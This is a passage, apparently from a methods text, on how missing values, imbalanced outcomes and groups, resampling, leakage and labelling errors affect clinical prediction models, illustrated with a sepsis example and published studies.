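For 233 of the 272 tests (86%), whether doctors ordered the test was associated with the patient's survival, whatever the result. Patients who had the test were more likely to die for 211 of these tests and less likely for 22. These 22 included cholesterol tests, which doctors at these hospitals typically ordered at routine check-ups.

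The timing of a test was often a better predictor than its result. In the models with two consecutive tests, the result or the timing improved the predictions for 174 kinds of test, and timing did better than the result for 118 of them (68%). For readmission within 30 days, timing did better for 56 of 70. For example, 85.4% of patients with a normal white-cell count at 4 am survived, compared with 93.0% of those whose count was abnormally low at 4 pm and 91.4% of those whose count was abnormally high at 4 pm. Timing is informative here because doctors seldom order blood tests in the middle of the night for people who seem well.

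Lactate was one of the 56 tests for which the result predicted better than the timing, although the two together predicted best. This is a good reason to use both in a sepsis model.

Agniel and colleagues deliberately used simple models with one kind of test at a time, so timing might add less to a model that also includes diagnoses and drugs. The hour of a test matters partly because early-morning tests are much more likely than afternoon tests to come from inpatients, and partly because some blood values vary naturally over the day. The researchers object to treating these patterns as noise, since the patterns reflect a doctor's judgement that may appear nowhere else in the record. They also warn that a model built on these patterns might be useful only at the two hospitals in the study.

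### Dropping incomplete rows

The simplest way to handle missing values is to delete every patient who has any, which is called complete-case analysis. If values are missing completely at random, this shrinks the sample but doesn't bias it. For example, if each of 20 columns is missing a random 5% of its values, only about 36% of the rows are complete (0.95^20).

Deleting clinical records that have missing values tends to leave the sickest patients in the data. *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) studied 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetic care. Anaesthetists grade general health on a scale, and the severely ill patients in class 4 had 5.05 times as many days with laboratory results as the healthy patients in class 1. In the sepsis example, deletion would leave only the 200 suspected patients, whose risk is 30%, compared with 6.8% for the whole hospital.

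This kind of selection can make a model look excellent. In *Mission imputable*, Saha Roy, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) predicted which COVID-19 patients would need intensive care, using MIMIC-IV, a public database of US hospital records. Only 317 of 3,337 patients had a value for every laboratory test. Of these, 281 (89%) went to intensive care, compared with 32% of all patients. The best model reached an AUROC of 0.99 on the complete cases, and about 0.90 on all patients once the researchers had filled in the missing values with a standard method. The lower figure is more relevant to a hospital because it includes patients whom doctors tested less thoroughly.

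The same researchers found the opposite pattern in data from a hospital in São Paulo, where filling the gaps raised one model's sensitivity (the share of COVID-19 infections it detected) from 32% to 58%. Filling the gaps also increased the number of infected patients in the data from 50 to 143, so the model had more cases to learn from and the researchers tested it on a different group of patients. Even the larger dataset was selective, because the researchers had already excluded 72% of the hospital's records for lacking the laboratory tests they needed.

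Deletion also doesn't settle how to handle a new patient with missing values. In *Real world deployment of a pancreatic cancer risk model*, the model could make predictions for only about an eighth as many patients without imputation as with it. Among that eighth, 2.7% of the patients in the highest-risk 1% were true cases, a higher share than with any imputation method. A developer who saw only this figure might choose the version that can't be used for most patients.

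Sometimes it makes almost no difference whether a model is trained on complete cases or imputed data. In *Enhanced cardiovascular risk prediction in the Western Pacific*, a study of Malaysian patients, a logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.769 when trained on complete cases and 0.768 when trained on imputed data. The researchers tested both versions on complete cases only, so the result provides no evidence about patients with missing values.

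### Filling the gaps

Single imputation fills each gap with one estimate, such as the mean, the patient's last recorded value or a prediction from the other columns. Carrying the last value forward works well for measurements that change slowly and that staff repeat often, but badly if the last value is months old. It can't be used if the patient has never had the test.

Filling each gap with a single estimate makes the data look more certain than they are. In the example, the 200 measured lactates have a standard deviation of 1.0, but adding 800 identical values lowers it to 0.45. Even a good prediction from the other columns leaves out the natural variation between patients. *Predicting missing values* (2026) therefore distinguishes imputation from prediction and recommends adding random noise to the estimates.

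Multiple imputation does this and also shows how uncertain the estimates are. The most common version, MICE (multiple imputation by chained equations), works as follows:

1. Fill every gap with a rough value, such as the mean of the column.
2. Take one column, say lactate, and use the patients with a real value to fit a model that predicts it from the other columns.
3. Replace each filled-in lactate with a random draw from the values that are likely under this model. Do the same for every other column, and go round all the columns several times.
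4. Repeat the whole process to create, for example, 30 completed datasets. Train a model on each and average their predictions.

Standard versions of this method assume that values are missing at random. In the sepsis example, every measured lactate comes from a patient whom doctors suspected of having sepsis. The method would estimate how lactate relates to temperature in these patients and apply that relation to the other 800. If the doctors' suspicion depended on something outside the record, the estimates would probably be too high in all 30 datasets, and the close agreement between the datasets would then be misleading.

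As with the Pima data, the imputation must not use the outcome. Digitale and colleagues also point out that the widely used R package for MICE is too slow for real-time predictions because it refits its models for each new case.

### Marking the gaps or leaving them empty

A missingness indicator is a column like the marker in the example, with a 1 where the value is missing and a 0 where it is real. The developers still fill the gap with something, but the model can treat the filled-in value differently from a real one. This is useful if the gaps carry information about the outcome. Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2024), in *Imputation for prediction*, found that indicators helped even when they had deleted values completely at random, which rules out any such information. When they shuffled the indicators within each row, the benefit disappeared. They suggest that the best prediction often jumps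 where a value is filled in, and that a model can learn the jump more easily when the gaps are marked.

Some models, such as XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, can accept empty cells and need no imputation. When XGBoost splits patients by lactate, it tries the untested patients on each side of the split and keeps the option with the smaller error. In the sepsis example, these patients would end up on the low-risk side. This helps with explanation because the model uses only recorded values, so no clinician has to interpret an invented lactate of 3.0.

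Indicators and models that accept gaps share a weakness, which is that they rely on the reasons for testing staying the same.

### When ordering habits change

Suppose the hospital in the example adopts the logistic regression with the marker and then starts measuring lactate in everyone. The 800 patients who would previously have gone untested are no sicker than before, but they now have measured values of about 1.2. In the training data, measured values came from suspected patients, so the model gives these 800 a risk of about 4.4% each instead of 1%. It predicts 35 cases among them, but 8 occur. The extra testing would improve the data but give staff many more false alarms.

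The reverse change is more dangerous. If a shortage of test kits stops all lactate testing, the records of the 200 suspected patients look like those of people nobody was worried about, and the model predicts 2 cases among them instead of 60. Digitale and colleagues left indicators out of their models because changes in practice can make them unreliable. They advise anyone using a model that accepts missing values to monitor patterns of missingness after deployment.

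Leaving out the indicators doesn't remove the problem. In *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift*, Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022) studied the case where record-keeping differs between two places but the patients don't. They assumed that staff fail to record some values completely at random and that the file doesn't show which values are missing. They proved that the best linear model for one place can then do arbitrarily worse in the other than a model that always predicts the average outcome. The difference in record-keeping changes how the recorded values relate to the outcome, but not how the true values do.

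Salvador, Sequeira and Cardoso (2026), in *When Does Task-Aware Imputation Matter?*, tested changes in missing values between training and use on 36 datasets, most of which had far more gaps in use. With standard imputation, models kept only about 70% of the accuracy they would have had with complete data. A method that trained the imputation and the prediction together kept about 82%. But when the share of missing values rose only from 10% to 30%, that method did slightly worse on average than the best standard one. The gaps were also artificial, and deleting values by formula doesn't fully reproduce a change in how doctors order tests.

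### How much does better imputation help?

Imputing missing values more accurately usually improves a model's predictions only a little. Le Morvan and Varoquaux deleted 20% or 50% of the values in 19 general-purpose datasets, filled them in by four methods of varying quality, and trained several kinds of model. They scored both the filled-in values and the final predictions by R², which is 1 for perfect estimates and 0 for always guessing the mean. Raising the R² of the filled-in values by 0.1 typically raised the R² of the predictions by 0.01 or less. With XGBoost, even an increase of 0.3 raised it by only about 0.0075.

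These conditions were favourable for imputation, because values that are missing completely at random are the easiest to estimate. When the chance that a value was missing depended on the value itself, better imputation helped even less, and without indicators it made XGBoost slightly worse on average. Mean imputation did comparatively well there, probably because a flexible model can use the repeated value as a sign that the original was missing, as the decision tree did with 3.0.

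Clinical comparisons have found similar results. *Comparison of Imputation Strategies for Incomplete Electronic Health Data* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight strategies on data about intensive care, breast cancer and COVID-19. MICE and a method based on decision trees estimated the deleted values most accurately, but neither produced a significantly different AUROC from filling in the median, with or without a missing-value indicator. With only three datasets, the comparison could have missed a small real difference.

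Digitale and colleagues created gaps in 300 copies of their intensive care data and predicted whether doctors could soon remove a child's breathing tube. Carrying the last value forward generally worked best, but its average advantage over the other imputation methods was only 1.28%. The number of gaps mattered more than the mechanism that produced them. The researchers had first completed the dataset by filling its original gaps from neighbouring values, which favours carrying the last value forward. That method still gave the most accurate estimates when they considered only values that staff had recorded.

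Mean imputation gave the least accurate estimates in the study. With boosted decision trees, it still led to predictions almost as good as the best method's, but with a linear model the predictions were noticeably worse. The sepsis example shows the same contrast.

A simple imputation method combined with a flexible model is therefore often good enough for developers who care only about predictions, but it may not be good enough for explaining the data. *Do we Need Dozens of Methods for Real World Missing Value Imputation?* (2025) warns that mean imputation can allow good predictions and still badly distort the distribution of the values. A histogram of the filled-in lactate column would show 80% of patients at exactly 3.0. Plots and summary tables for clinicians should therefore use the recorded values and report the gaps separately.

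How researchers handle missing values can also change which features appear to matter. In the US data that Saha Roy and colleagues used, the model trained on complete cases relied heavily on carbon dioxide levels in the blood. After imputation, acidity and oxygen levels were also among the top predictors. A clinician who saw only one of these rankings could not tell how much of it was due to the disease and how much to the handling of missing values.

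### Gaps that differ between groups of patients

Staff don't measure all groups of patients equally often. *Moving beyond the empty cell* (El Mir, de Sousa and colleagues, 2026) describes a night shift in intensive care. To check the blood sugar of a patient who doesn't speak English, a nurse may have to wake the patient and find an interpreter. It is easier to let the patient sleep, which leaves a gap in the record that has nothing to do with the patient's health.

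The cited figures come from a 2024 study by Teotia and colleagues of almost 25,000 patients in MIMIC-IV. English speakers had their blood sugar measured 8% more often than other patients. Black and Hispanic patients had theirs measured 6% and 11% more often than white patients, after adjustment for how ill they were. The differences are small, and all three confidence intervals start at 1%, so the true differences could be close to zero. They also don't consistently favor advantaged groups, so we can't assume that a disadvantaged group always has fewer measurements. The study did not establish why staff measured some patients less often, so the interpreter explanation is plausible but unproven.

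Even so, such gaps could harm patients. Suppose 100 patients in the sepsis example need an interpreter and are as ill as everyone else. Doctors would normally test 20 of them, but because of the language barrier they test only 10. The 10 missed patients have a risk of 30%, but the model with the marker gives them 1%, so it predicts 0.1 cases among them instead of 3. If few patients need an interpreter, this error will hardly change the overall AUROC.

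El Mir and colleagues argue that clinical data are essentially never missing at random, and that statistical methods hide the social causes of the gaps. The first claim seems too strong. If language affects testing and the record includes each patient's language, an imputation method can account for it, and "missing at random" may then be a reasonable approximation. But they are right that someone has to know about the night shift before thinking to include language. Imputing a value later also doesn't help a patient whose low blood sugar went undetected because no one tested for it at the time.

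Counting missing values by language, ethnicity and hour of the day would reveal such differences before training, though a difference may arise simply because one group was sicker. The count does not cover people who have no record. El Mir and colleagues give the example of Indigenous Australians, who are almost four times as likely as other Australians to leave intensive care against medical advice, after which the hospital can't record anything about them.

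### What published studies report

Readers of published studies can rarely tell how missing values might have affected a model. Nijman, Leeuwenberg and colleagues (2022), in *Missing data is poorly handled and reported in prediction model studies*, reviewed 152 studies from 2018 and 2019 that used machine learning for clinical predictions. Of these, 56 reported nothing about missing data, and another 46 described how they had handled it but not how much was missing. Only 50, about a third, reported both.

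Deletion was the most common approach, used in 65 of the 96 studies, and 43 of these kept only complete cases. Eight studies used multiple imputation, and seven used models that can handle missing values directly. Practice may have improved since 2019, and the comparisons above suggest that multiple imputation is often unnecessary for prediction. Only 7 of the 96 studies suggested why values were missing, which is harder to excuse than the rare use of multiple imputation. A hospital considering one of these models needs those reasons to judge whether its own staff order tests in the same way.

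## What happens when some outcomes or patients are rare?

Even complete records can contain very little about the patients who matter most. Suppose a hospital has records of 1,000 stays, each by a different patient. Sepsis occurred in 50 stays (5%), and 100 of the patients were from an ethnic minority. Class imbalance is a large difference between the numbers of records with and without the outcome, here 50 and 950. Group imbalance is a large difference between the numbers of records from different groups of patients, here 100 and 900. If sepsis is equally common in both groups, only five records describe a minority patient with sepsis.

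People use "balancing the data" to mean correcting for rare outcomes or for rare patients, but fixing one doesn't fix the other. If the developers copy the sepsis records until they make up half the dataset, the minority's share stays at 10%. The dataset would then contain about 95 records of minority patients with sepsis, all from the same five people.

### Why accuracy misleads

Always answering "no" would be right for 95% of these stays but miss all 50 cases. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026) cites an early example from mammography. A decision tree was right about 97% of the time, but always giving the more common answer would have been right 97.68% of the time.

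Studies still report accuracy in this way. *Evaluating machine learning models for stroke prediction based on clinical variables* (2025) reports 95.11% accuracy for its two best models, but adds that all its models had poor recall (sensitivity, the share of true cases found). The data came from Kaggle, where the best-known stroke file covers 5,110 people, 249 of whom had a stroke. If the researchers used that file and tested on a fifth of it, about 50 of the 1,022 people in the test set would have had a stroke, and a model that never predicted a stroke would also score 95.11%.

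The same models had an AUROC of 0.836, so they could rank people by risk. The problem is probably the cut-off. Software usually counts a predicted risk above 50% as a "yes", and very few people in such a dataset have a risk that high.

In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) argue that class imbalance is mostly a problem of measurement, and they recommend choosing the risk cut-off on clinical grounds. A cut-off of 10%, for example, means accepting up to nine false alarms for each true case.

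They illustrate this with 3,369 premenopausal women who had surgery for a tumour in or near an ovary, 20% of whom had a malignant tumour. A logistic regression used the woman's age, the size of the tumour and the number of small growths in it. At a cut-off of 50%, it detected only 31% of the malignant tumours in the test set. The researchers then lowered the cut-off to 19.2%, the share of malignant tumours in the training set. At that cut-off, the same model had a sensitivity of roughly 70% and a specificity (the share of benign tumours correctly identified) of roughly 75%. Balancing the training data gave about the same result.

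### How resampling works

Many developers change the training data instead of the cut-off. The simplest method is random undersampling. In the sepsis example, it keeps all 50 sepsis records and a random 50 of the others, and discards the remaining 900. Random oversampling keeps every record and adds copies of the sepsis records until there are 950, so each appears 19 times on average. Class weights have a similar effect without copying, by counting an error on a sepsis record 19 times as heavily as one on any other record.

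SMOTE (synthetic minority over-sampling technique) creates artificial patients instead of copies. Intharah and colleagues counted 34,416 works that cite the 2002 paper that introduced it. It works as follows:

1. Pick a patient with sepsis, say one with a temperature of 38.0 °C and a lactate of 2.0.
2. Find the five most similar patients with sepsis and choose one of them at random, say one with 39.0 °C and 4.0.
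3. Draw a random number between 0 and 1, say 0.3, and go that fraction of the way from the first patient to the second. This gives 38.3 °C and 2.6.
4. Add the new patient to the training set with the label "sepsis", and repeat until the two classes are the same size.

Some of these artificial patients could not exist. Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, warn that SMOTE can interpolate between categories, which might produce a patient who is 30% of the way from male to female. The false zeros in the Pima data would cause a less visible problem. SMOTE might interpolate between a woman with a false insulin level of 0 and a woman with a real level of 200, and create an artificial patient with a level of 60. That looks like an ordinary measurement, so a later check for zeros would miss it.

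Any plot or summary of the data should therefore use the records from before resampling. A table made afterwards would show sepsis in half of all stays. Resampling can also affect explanations of the model. Intharah and colleagues cite a study of software defects in which rebalancing changed which features were important to the model's predictions.

### What balancing does to predicted risks

If 10 of 100 patients with the same model inputs develop sepsis, their true risk is 10%. Undersampling keeps all 10 but only one in 19 of the other 90, or about 4.7 patients. Their risk in the balanced data is therefore 10 / 14.7, or about 68%, and a model that fits these data well will predict that figure.

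The odds of an outcome are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. In general, if a share π of the original records has the outcome, balancing the classes multiplies the odds by k = (1 − π) / π. If π is 5%, k is 0.95 / 0.05 = 19. A true risk of 10% has odds of 1/9, which become 19/9, or a probability of 68%. A true risk of 1% becomes 16%, and one of 30% becomes 89%. The patients stay in the same order of risk, so the AUROC doesn't change.

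To correct a predicted risk q, the developers divide its odds by k again:

corrected risk = q / (q + k(1 − q))

For q = 0.68 and k = 19, this gives 0.10. The correction needs only the original share of patients with the outcome, not new data.

The rule can be checked against published results. Andersen and colleagues retrained models with and without balancing on ten clinical datasets covering 605,842 patients. Their study and one by van den Goorbergh and colleagues report calibration intercepts, which measure how far the predicted odds are from the observed odds on a logarithmic scale. The last column of the table converts these intercepts into multiples.

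| Outcome and model, after undersampling | Share with outcome | Expected: odds too high by | Observed: odds too high by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes in the Pima data, logistic regression | 34.9% | 1.9 times | 1.9 times |
| Malignant ovarian tumour, logistic regression | 19.2% | 4.2 times | 4.5 times |
| Self-reported diabetes, neural network | 13.9% | 6.2 times | 6.2 times |
| Coronary artery disease, logistic regression | 11.1% | 8.0 times | 8.3 times |
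| Death in hospital with sepsis, gradient boosting | 7.4% | 12.5 times | 12.7 times |
| Death within 48 hours in intensive care, gradient boosting | 4.6% | 20.7 times | 23.6 times |
| Undiagnosed type 2 diabetes, XGBoost | 4.0% | 24.0 times | 30.6 times |

The match is close for most of these models. In the last row, the odds were already 1.2 times too high without balancing, which accounts for most of the difference. The rule fits poorly in three of the other datasets that Andersen and colleagues used. In two of them, even the model trained on the original data overestimated the odds more than tenfold, so balancing was not the only problem. One possible reason is that the original model already weighted the classes.

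Class weights can cause the same harm. *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, a systematic review, lists imbalance correction among the methodological problems it found. The developers of one model gave people who died by suicide a weight of 124/125 and everyone else a weight of 1/125. By the same arithmetic, a person with a true risk of 1% would get a predicted risk of about 56%.

Such errors matter when doctors use the predicted risk to decide on treatment. In the ovarian cancer example, van den Goorbergh and colleagues calculated the net benefit, which subtracts the harm of unnecessary treatment from the benefit of necessary treatment. The models trained on balanced data had a negative net benefit when the cut-off for treatment was a predicted risk of 30% or higher, so using them would have been worse than treating nobody.

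### Why the correction can fail after SMOTE

The correction assumes that balancing changes how many patients have the outcome but not what those patients look like. Random undersampling meets this assumption, apart from chance variation. SMOTE breaks it by creating artificial patients that lie between real ones, which changes how patient characteristics are distributed.

*The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) tested the correction on models trained with SMOTE. The correction did not help, as the average gap between predicted and observed risks went from 0.090 to 0.096. Isotonic regression, which uses held-out records to fit a non-decreasing curve from predicted to observed risks, did repair the calibration.

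Dividing the odds by k can overcorrect them. In Andersen and colleagues' results for undiagnosed diabetes, XGBoost trained with SMOTE gave odds about 6 times too high, rather than the expected 24 times, so dividing by 24 would have made them about four times too low.

Researchers disagree somewhat about how much recalibration can repair. Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024), in *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*, conclude that recalibration often fails to restore calibration. However, their procedure only shifted all predictions up or down on the logarithmic scale, so it could not correct predictions that were too extreme, a common fault after oversampling. A more flexible method might have done better, although it needs enough held-out cases to fit a curve.

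### Does balancing improve the ranking?

Van den Goorbergh and colleagues found that balancing never raised the median AUROC of logistic regression models in simulations where 1% of patients had the outcome. AUROC measures how well a model ranks patients, and better ranking would have been a reason to balance the data and then recalibrate the model. They simulated 24 scenarios, varying the training set size (2,500 or 5,000), the number of predictors (3 to 24) and the share of patients with the outcome (30%, 10% or 1%). They ran each scenario 2,000 times and tested the models on 100,000 new cases.

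Undersampling was often worse because it discards so much data. When 1% of 2,500 patients have the outcome, it leaves about 25 patients with the outcome and 25 without. Standard logistic regression with 24 predictors could not produce a stable solution from so few records.

Carriero and colleagues extended the test to other algorithms. They simulated 18 scenarios with an outcome in 50%, 20% or 2% of patients, and drew 2,000 datasets for each. On every dataset they trained 30 models, pairing each of six algorithms with each of four corrections and with no correction. When 20% of patients had the outcome, the standard algorithms were well calibrated without correction. Every correction made them overestimate risk, except when random oversampling was used with random forest, an algorithm that averages many decision trees.

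The effect on ranking depended on the algorithm. The table gives the median AUROC when 2% of patients had the outcome.

| Algorithm | No correction | Undersampling | Oversampling | SMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Support vector machine | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Random forest | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| XGBoost | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.78 |

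The support vector machine, which fits the boundary that best separates the two classes, improved a lot, but its best result only equalled that of logistic regression without any correction. The simulated data suited logistic regression fairly well, so the comparison might turn out differently on other data.

The researchers then predicted death within 90 days for intensive care patients from the MIMIC-III database. They trained on 976 patients and tested on 33,122. Every correction led to overestimated risks, including random forest with oversampling, which had done well in the simulations. Resampling worsened the ranking for every algorithm except the support vector machine, whose ranking improved slightly.

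Results from real clinical data have since been much the same. Across the ten datasets of Andersen and colleagues, the median change in AUROC was −0.002 for oversampling, −0.004 for undersampling and −0.01 for SMOTE. Undersampling clearly helped only in predicting low blood sugar in intensive care. In that dataset of 3.7 million measurements, it raised the AUROC from 0.88 to 0.91 but made the risk estimates much worse.

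### The case for balancing

Some evidence does favour balancing. Intharah and colleagues describe a 2019 benchmark by Kovács, who ran 85 oversampling methods on 104 datasets. On average, SMOTE raised the AUROC from 0.857 to 0.900 for support vector machines and from 0.812 to 0.881 for single decision trees. Kovács did not test strong combinations of trees, such as XGBoost, or compare SMOTE with a lower cut-off. Elor and Averbuch-Elor later found that balancing helped weak algorithms but not strong ones, which would explain why studies of balancing report different results.

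In their own tests on 42 tasks, Intharah and colleagues compared SMOTE with no resampling. SMOTE did better in 83.5% of comparisons by G-mean, which combines sensitivity and specificity at a fixed cut-off, but in only 49.7% by AUROC. For random forest and gradient boosting, choosing a better cut-off improved the G-mean more than SMOTE did. SMOTE also slightly worsened TabPFN-3.5, a recent model pretrained on artificial tables, reducing its AUROC by a median of 0.017.

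The opposing view is still common. *Resampling methods for class imbalance in clinical prediction models* (Abdelhay, Shatnawi and colleagues, 2025), a plan for a review of 15 years of research, starts from the premise that imbalance "systematically reduces the sensitivity and fairness of medical prediction models". The claim about sensitivity is true if the cut-off stays at 50%, but the ovarian cancer example shows that lowering the cut-off can solve that problem without harming the risk estimates.

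It therefore seems best to train on the original records and choose the cut-off afterwards. A team with millions of records might still undersample to save computing time, if it corrects the predicted risks. Andersen and colleagues tested only full balancing, so milder ratios, such as one case for every four non-cases, might do less harm.

The number of cases matters more than their share of the dataset. A dataset with 5,000 cases among 100,000 patients has the same imbalance as one with 50 among 1,000, but a model can learn far more from the larger dataset. During data exploration, developers should therefore report the number of patients with the outcome as well as the percentage.

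### Oversampling before the split

Resampling can also invalidate a model's test. If developers create artificial patients before they split the data, some of those patients will have values between those of a patient in the training set and one in the test set. The model then trains on near-copies of the patients it is tested on.

Vandewiele, Dehaene and colleagues (2020), in *Overly Optimistic Prediction Results on Imbalanced Data*, found this error in research on preterm birth. The studies used a public set of 300 recordings of the electrical activity of the uterus, each from a different pregnancy, of which only 38 ended in preterm birth. Many reported near-perfect predictions, although doctors find preterm birth very hard to predict.

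To show how large the effect can be, the researchers first generated 10,000 records with five random features and labelled 10% of the records positive at random, so the features had no real relationship to the labels. A model had an AUROC of 0.48, about the same as guessing, when they applied SMOTE after the split, and 0.95 when they applied it before.

They then rebuilt the methods of 11 suspect studies. Seven of these studies had reported AUROCs between 0.89 and 0.99, and their rebuilt versions scored between 0.92 and 0.99 with oversampling before the split. With oversampling after the split, all 11 methods scored between 0.47 and 0.62. The rebuilt methods may differ slightly from the originals, but small differences are very unlikely to explain so large a drop.

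Correct oversampling still raised the AUROC in all 11 cases, by between 0.02 and 0.11. This provides some support for balancing small datasets. But with only 38 preterm births, an AUROC near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.05, so many of these gains could be due to chance.

Readers can sometimes detect the error without rebuilding anything. *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* (2023) describes tests of whether published scores are possible for a given dataset, and applies them to the preterm birth studies. For example, if a model classifies each of the 38 preterm pregnancies once, its sensitivity can be 37/38 (97.4%) or 100%, but not 99%. A reported 99% would suggest that the test set contained artificial patients.

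The error remains common. Intharah and colleagues randomly sampled studies that applied existing resampling methods to a practical problem, about a third of them medical, and obtained the full text of 110. In 46 of these, the researchers resampled the whole dataset before splitting it, and another 23 did not specify the order. Of the 39 studies published since 2024, 13 made the error. Only 2 of the 110 assessed calibration, so most readers could not have noticed the overestimated risks either.

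### When a group of patients is rare

A model that works well overall can still work badly for a small group. Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*. They trained neural networks to recognise chest diseases on two large public collections of X-rays, with women providing 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the training images. They tested each network separately on women and men.

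The networks generally did worse on whichever sex was scarce in the training data. The drop in performance was largest when that sex was absent, but even when it made up 25% of the training set, average performance for that sex was significantly lower than with a balanced set. Because the researchers varied the sex ratio themselves, this is stronger evidence than a comparison of existing models would be.

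Skin images show a similar gap. For *Disparities in dermatology AI performance on a diverse, curated clinical image set* (2022), Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues collected 656 photographs from 570 patients, with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses. They matched patients with the darkest skin to patients with the lightest skin by type of diagnosis, age, sex and date of the photograph. Three existing models that separate malignant from benign spots had AUROCs of 0.64, 0.61 and 0.72 on the lightest skin, but 0.55, 0.50 and 0.57 on the darkest.

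Further training on some of the new photographs closed the performance gap between light and dark skin, which suggests that the earlier training data caused at least part of it. But this doesn't show how much a better balance of skin tones helped, because the models also gained new images from the same clinics and more reliable labels. The dermatologists who judged the photographs also did worse on dark skin. Labels for dark skin may therefore be less accurate where doctors label training images by eye, and adding more images labelled the same way would not fix that.

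### When balancing groups changes little

Other studies found that the mix of patients mattered less. In *Feature robustness and sex differences in medical imaging* (2022), Petersen, Feragen and colleagues trained models to detect Alzheimer's disease from brain scans, varying the share of women in the training set. A logistic regression based on the volumes of selected brain regions performed about the same regardless of that share. A neural network trained on the full scans generally improved for both sexes with more women in the training set. Neither model showed the pattern Larrazabal and colleagues had found.

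*Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias for Chest X-ray Diagnosis?* (Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues, 2023) found gaps in diagnostic performance between women and men that the mix of women and men in the training data could not fully explain. The gaps also differed greatly between two public collections. The researchers suspected that breast tissue obscured the lungs, but removing that part of the images did not close the gaps.

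A small example shows why the results can differ. Suppose a high value of some blood marker means a 40% risk of disease in group A but only 10% in group B. The training set contains 90 patients from group A with a high value and 10 from group B. The possible results are:

- If the model can't tell the groups apart, it learns a risk of 37% (37 cases among 100 patients). This is nearly right for group A and far too high for group B.
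- If the developers give both groups equal weight, the same model learns a risk of 25%, which is 15 points wrong for everyone.
- If the model can tell the groups apart and is flexible enough, it can learn 40% and 10% without any balancing. But the second figure is based on only ten patients and is very uncertain.
- If a high value means the same in both groups, the mix makes no difference to the risk that the model learns.

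The logistic regression for Alzheimer's disease may be an example of the last case, since a few brain volumes could well have a similar meaning in women and men. A neural network that learns from whole images has many more ways to pick up details typical of one group, so it may need more examples from each. Balancing the groups cannot help where one group's images or labels are worse.

Closing a gap between groups at one hospital may also not close it at another. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared several methods for reducing such gaps, including rebalancing, on X-rays and on images of skin and eyes. The methods reduced the gaps for new patients from the same source as the training data, but the models with the smallest gaps there often did not have the smallest gaps on data from elsewhere.

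Balancing the outcome is not a reliable way to help a neglected group either. Intharah and colleagues found only five studies that compared gaps between groups with and without oversampling. Four found that oversampling did no harm, and one had mixed results. This is too little evidence to show whether oversampling helps.

Developers can see the risk to a small group before training by counting the patients with the outcome in each group. In the sepsis example, the minority has five such patients. A test set with a fifth of the records would contain about one of them, too few to reveal even a serious failure. More records from the minority would improve both the training and the test. In the blood marker example, the developers would need about 140 group B patients with a high value, instead of ten, to estimate their 10% risk to within five percentage points.

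## What do wrong labels, duplicates and mistimed entries do to a model?

A large dataset with few missing values can still make a model unreliable. Labels may be wrong, the same patient may appear in both the training and test sets, or an entry may date from after the prediction would be made. Summary tables rarely reveal these faults because each affected record looks normal.

### How a few labelling errors add up

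Suppose a rule based on billing codes labels 2,000 hospital stays, of which 100 (5%) really involved sepsis. The rule has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, so it correctly labels 90 of the 100 sepsis stays and wrongly labels 95 of the other 1,900 as sepsis. Only 90 of the 185 positive labels, about 49%, are correct, even though the rule is right for almost 95% of all stays.

If the errors are random within each group, a patient with a true risk p gets a positive label with probability 0.9p + 0.05(1 − p), or 0.05 + 0.85p. A model that fits these labels well predicts a risk of 5% for a patient whose true risk is zero, and 13.5% for a patient whose true risk is 10%. As with balanced data, this harms the calibration, but it doesn't harm the ranking if there are enough records. Developers can reverse the formula if they know the rule's sensitivity and specificity. Clinicians have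 to check a random sample of records, including some with negative labels, to estimate these.

Wrong labels also distort test results. A model that gave every true case a risk of 100% and everyone else 0% would have an AUROC of 1 when scored against the truth, but only about 0.74 when scored against these labels.

Real labelling errors are often not random. *Experimental Evaluation and Development of a Silver-Standard for the MIMIC-III Clinical Coding* (2020) used software to find diagnoses in hospital discharge summaries, compared them with the codes on file, and concluded that missing codes were more common in complex cases. If so, the patients with the most illnesses are the most likely to have a false "no", and the simple formula no longer works.

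A careless labelling rule can make most of the positive labels false. In *Leakage- and Label-Aware Benchmarking of Class-Imbalance Strategies for Multimodal Chest X-Ray*, Bui, Tran and colleagues (2026) audited a published dataset of 29,083 chest X-rays from 10,479 patients in the MIMIC databases. Its labels came from a keyword search of diagnosis code titles. Only 11.1% of the patients labelled with tuberculosis had a code for the disease. The others had codes for things like a reaction to the tuberculin skin test. The most frequent match for "fracture" was a code for osteoporosis without a current fracture, and the "lung cancer" label included cancer anywhere in the body.

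Listing the matching titles before training would have revealed these errors. When the researchers restricted "lung cancer" to tumours that began in the lung or its airways, the AUROC of one image model rose from 0.650 to 0.818. Some of that gain may have come from an easier prediction task, since the new label also describes a different group of patients.

### Labels taken from X-ray reports

ChestX-ray14 is a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients of the US National Institutes of Health. Its developers labelled the images with software that searched the radiologists' reports for disease names and discarded negated ones, such as "no pneumonia". They expected the labels to be more than 90% accurate.

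Oakden-Rayner (2019), a radiologist, checked the labels by eye in *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets*. He looked at 50 images for each label and accepted the label if the image could plausibly show the finding. The table compares his results with the developers' estimates, which came from a different collection of X-rays.

| Label | True on inspection | Developers' estimate |
|---|---|---|
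| Pneumothorax (air around the lung) | 90% | 90% |
| Nodule | 76% | 96% |
| Normal | 76% | 87% |
| Pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) | 74% | 93% |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 70% | 100% |
| Pneumonia | 60% | 66% |
| Fibrosis (scarring) | 46% | none |
| Emphysema | 14% | none |

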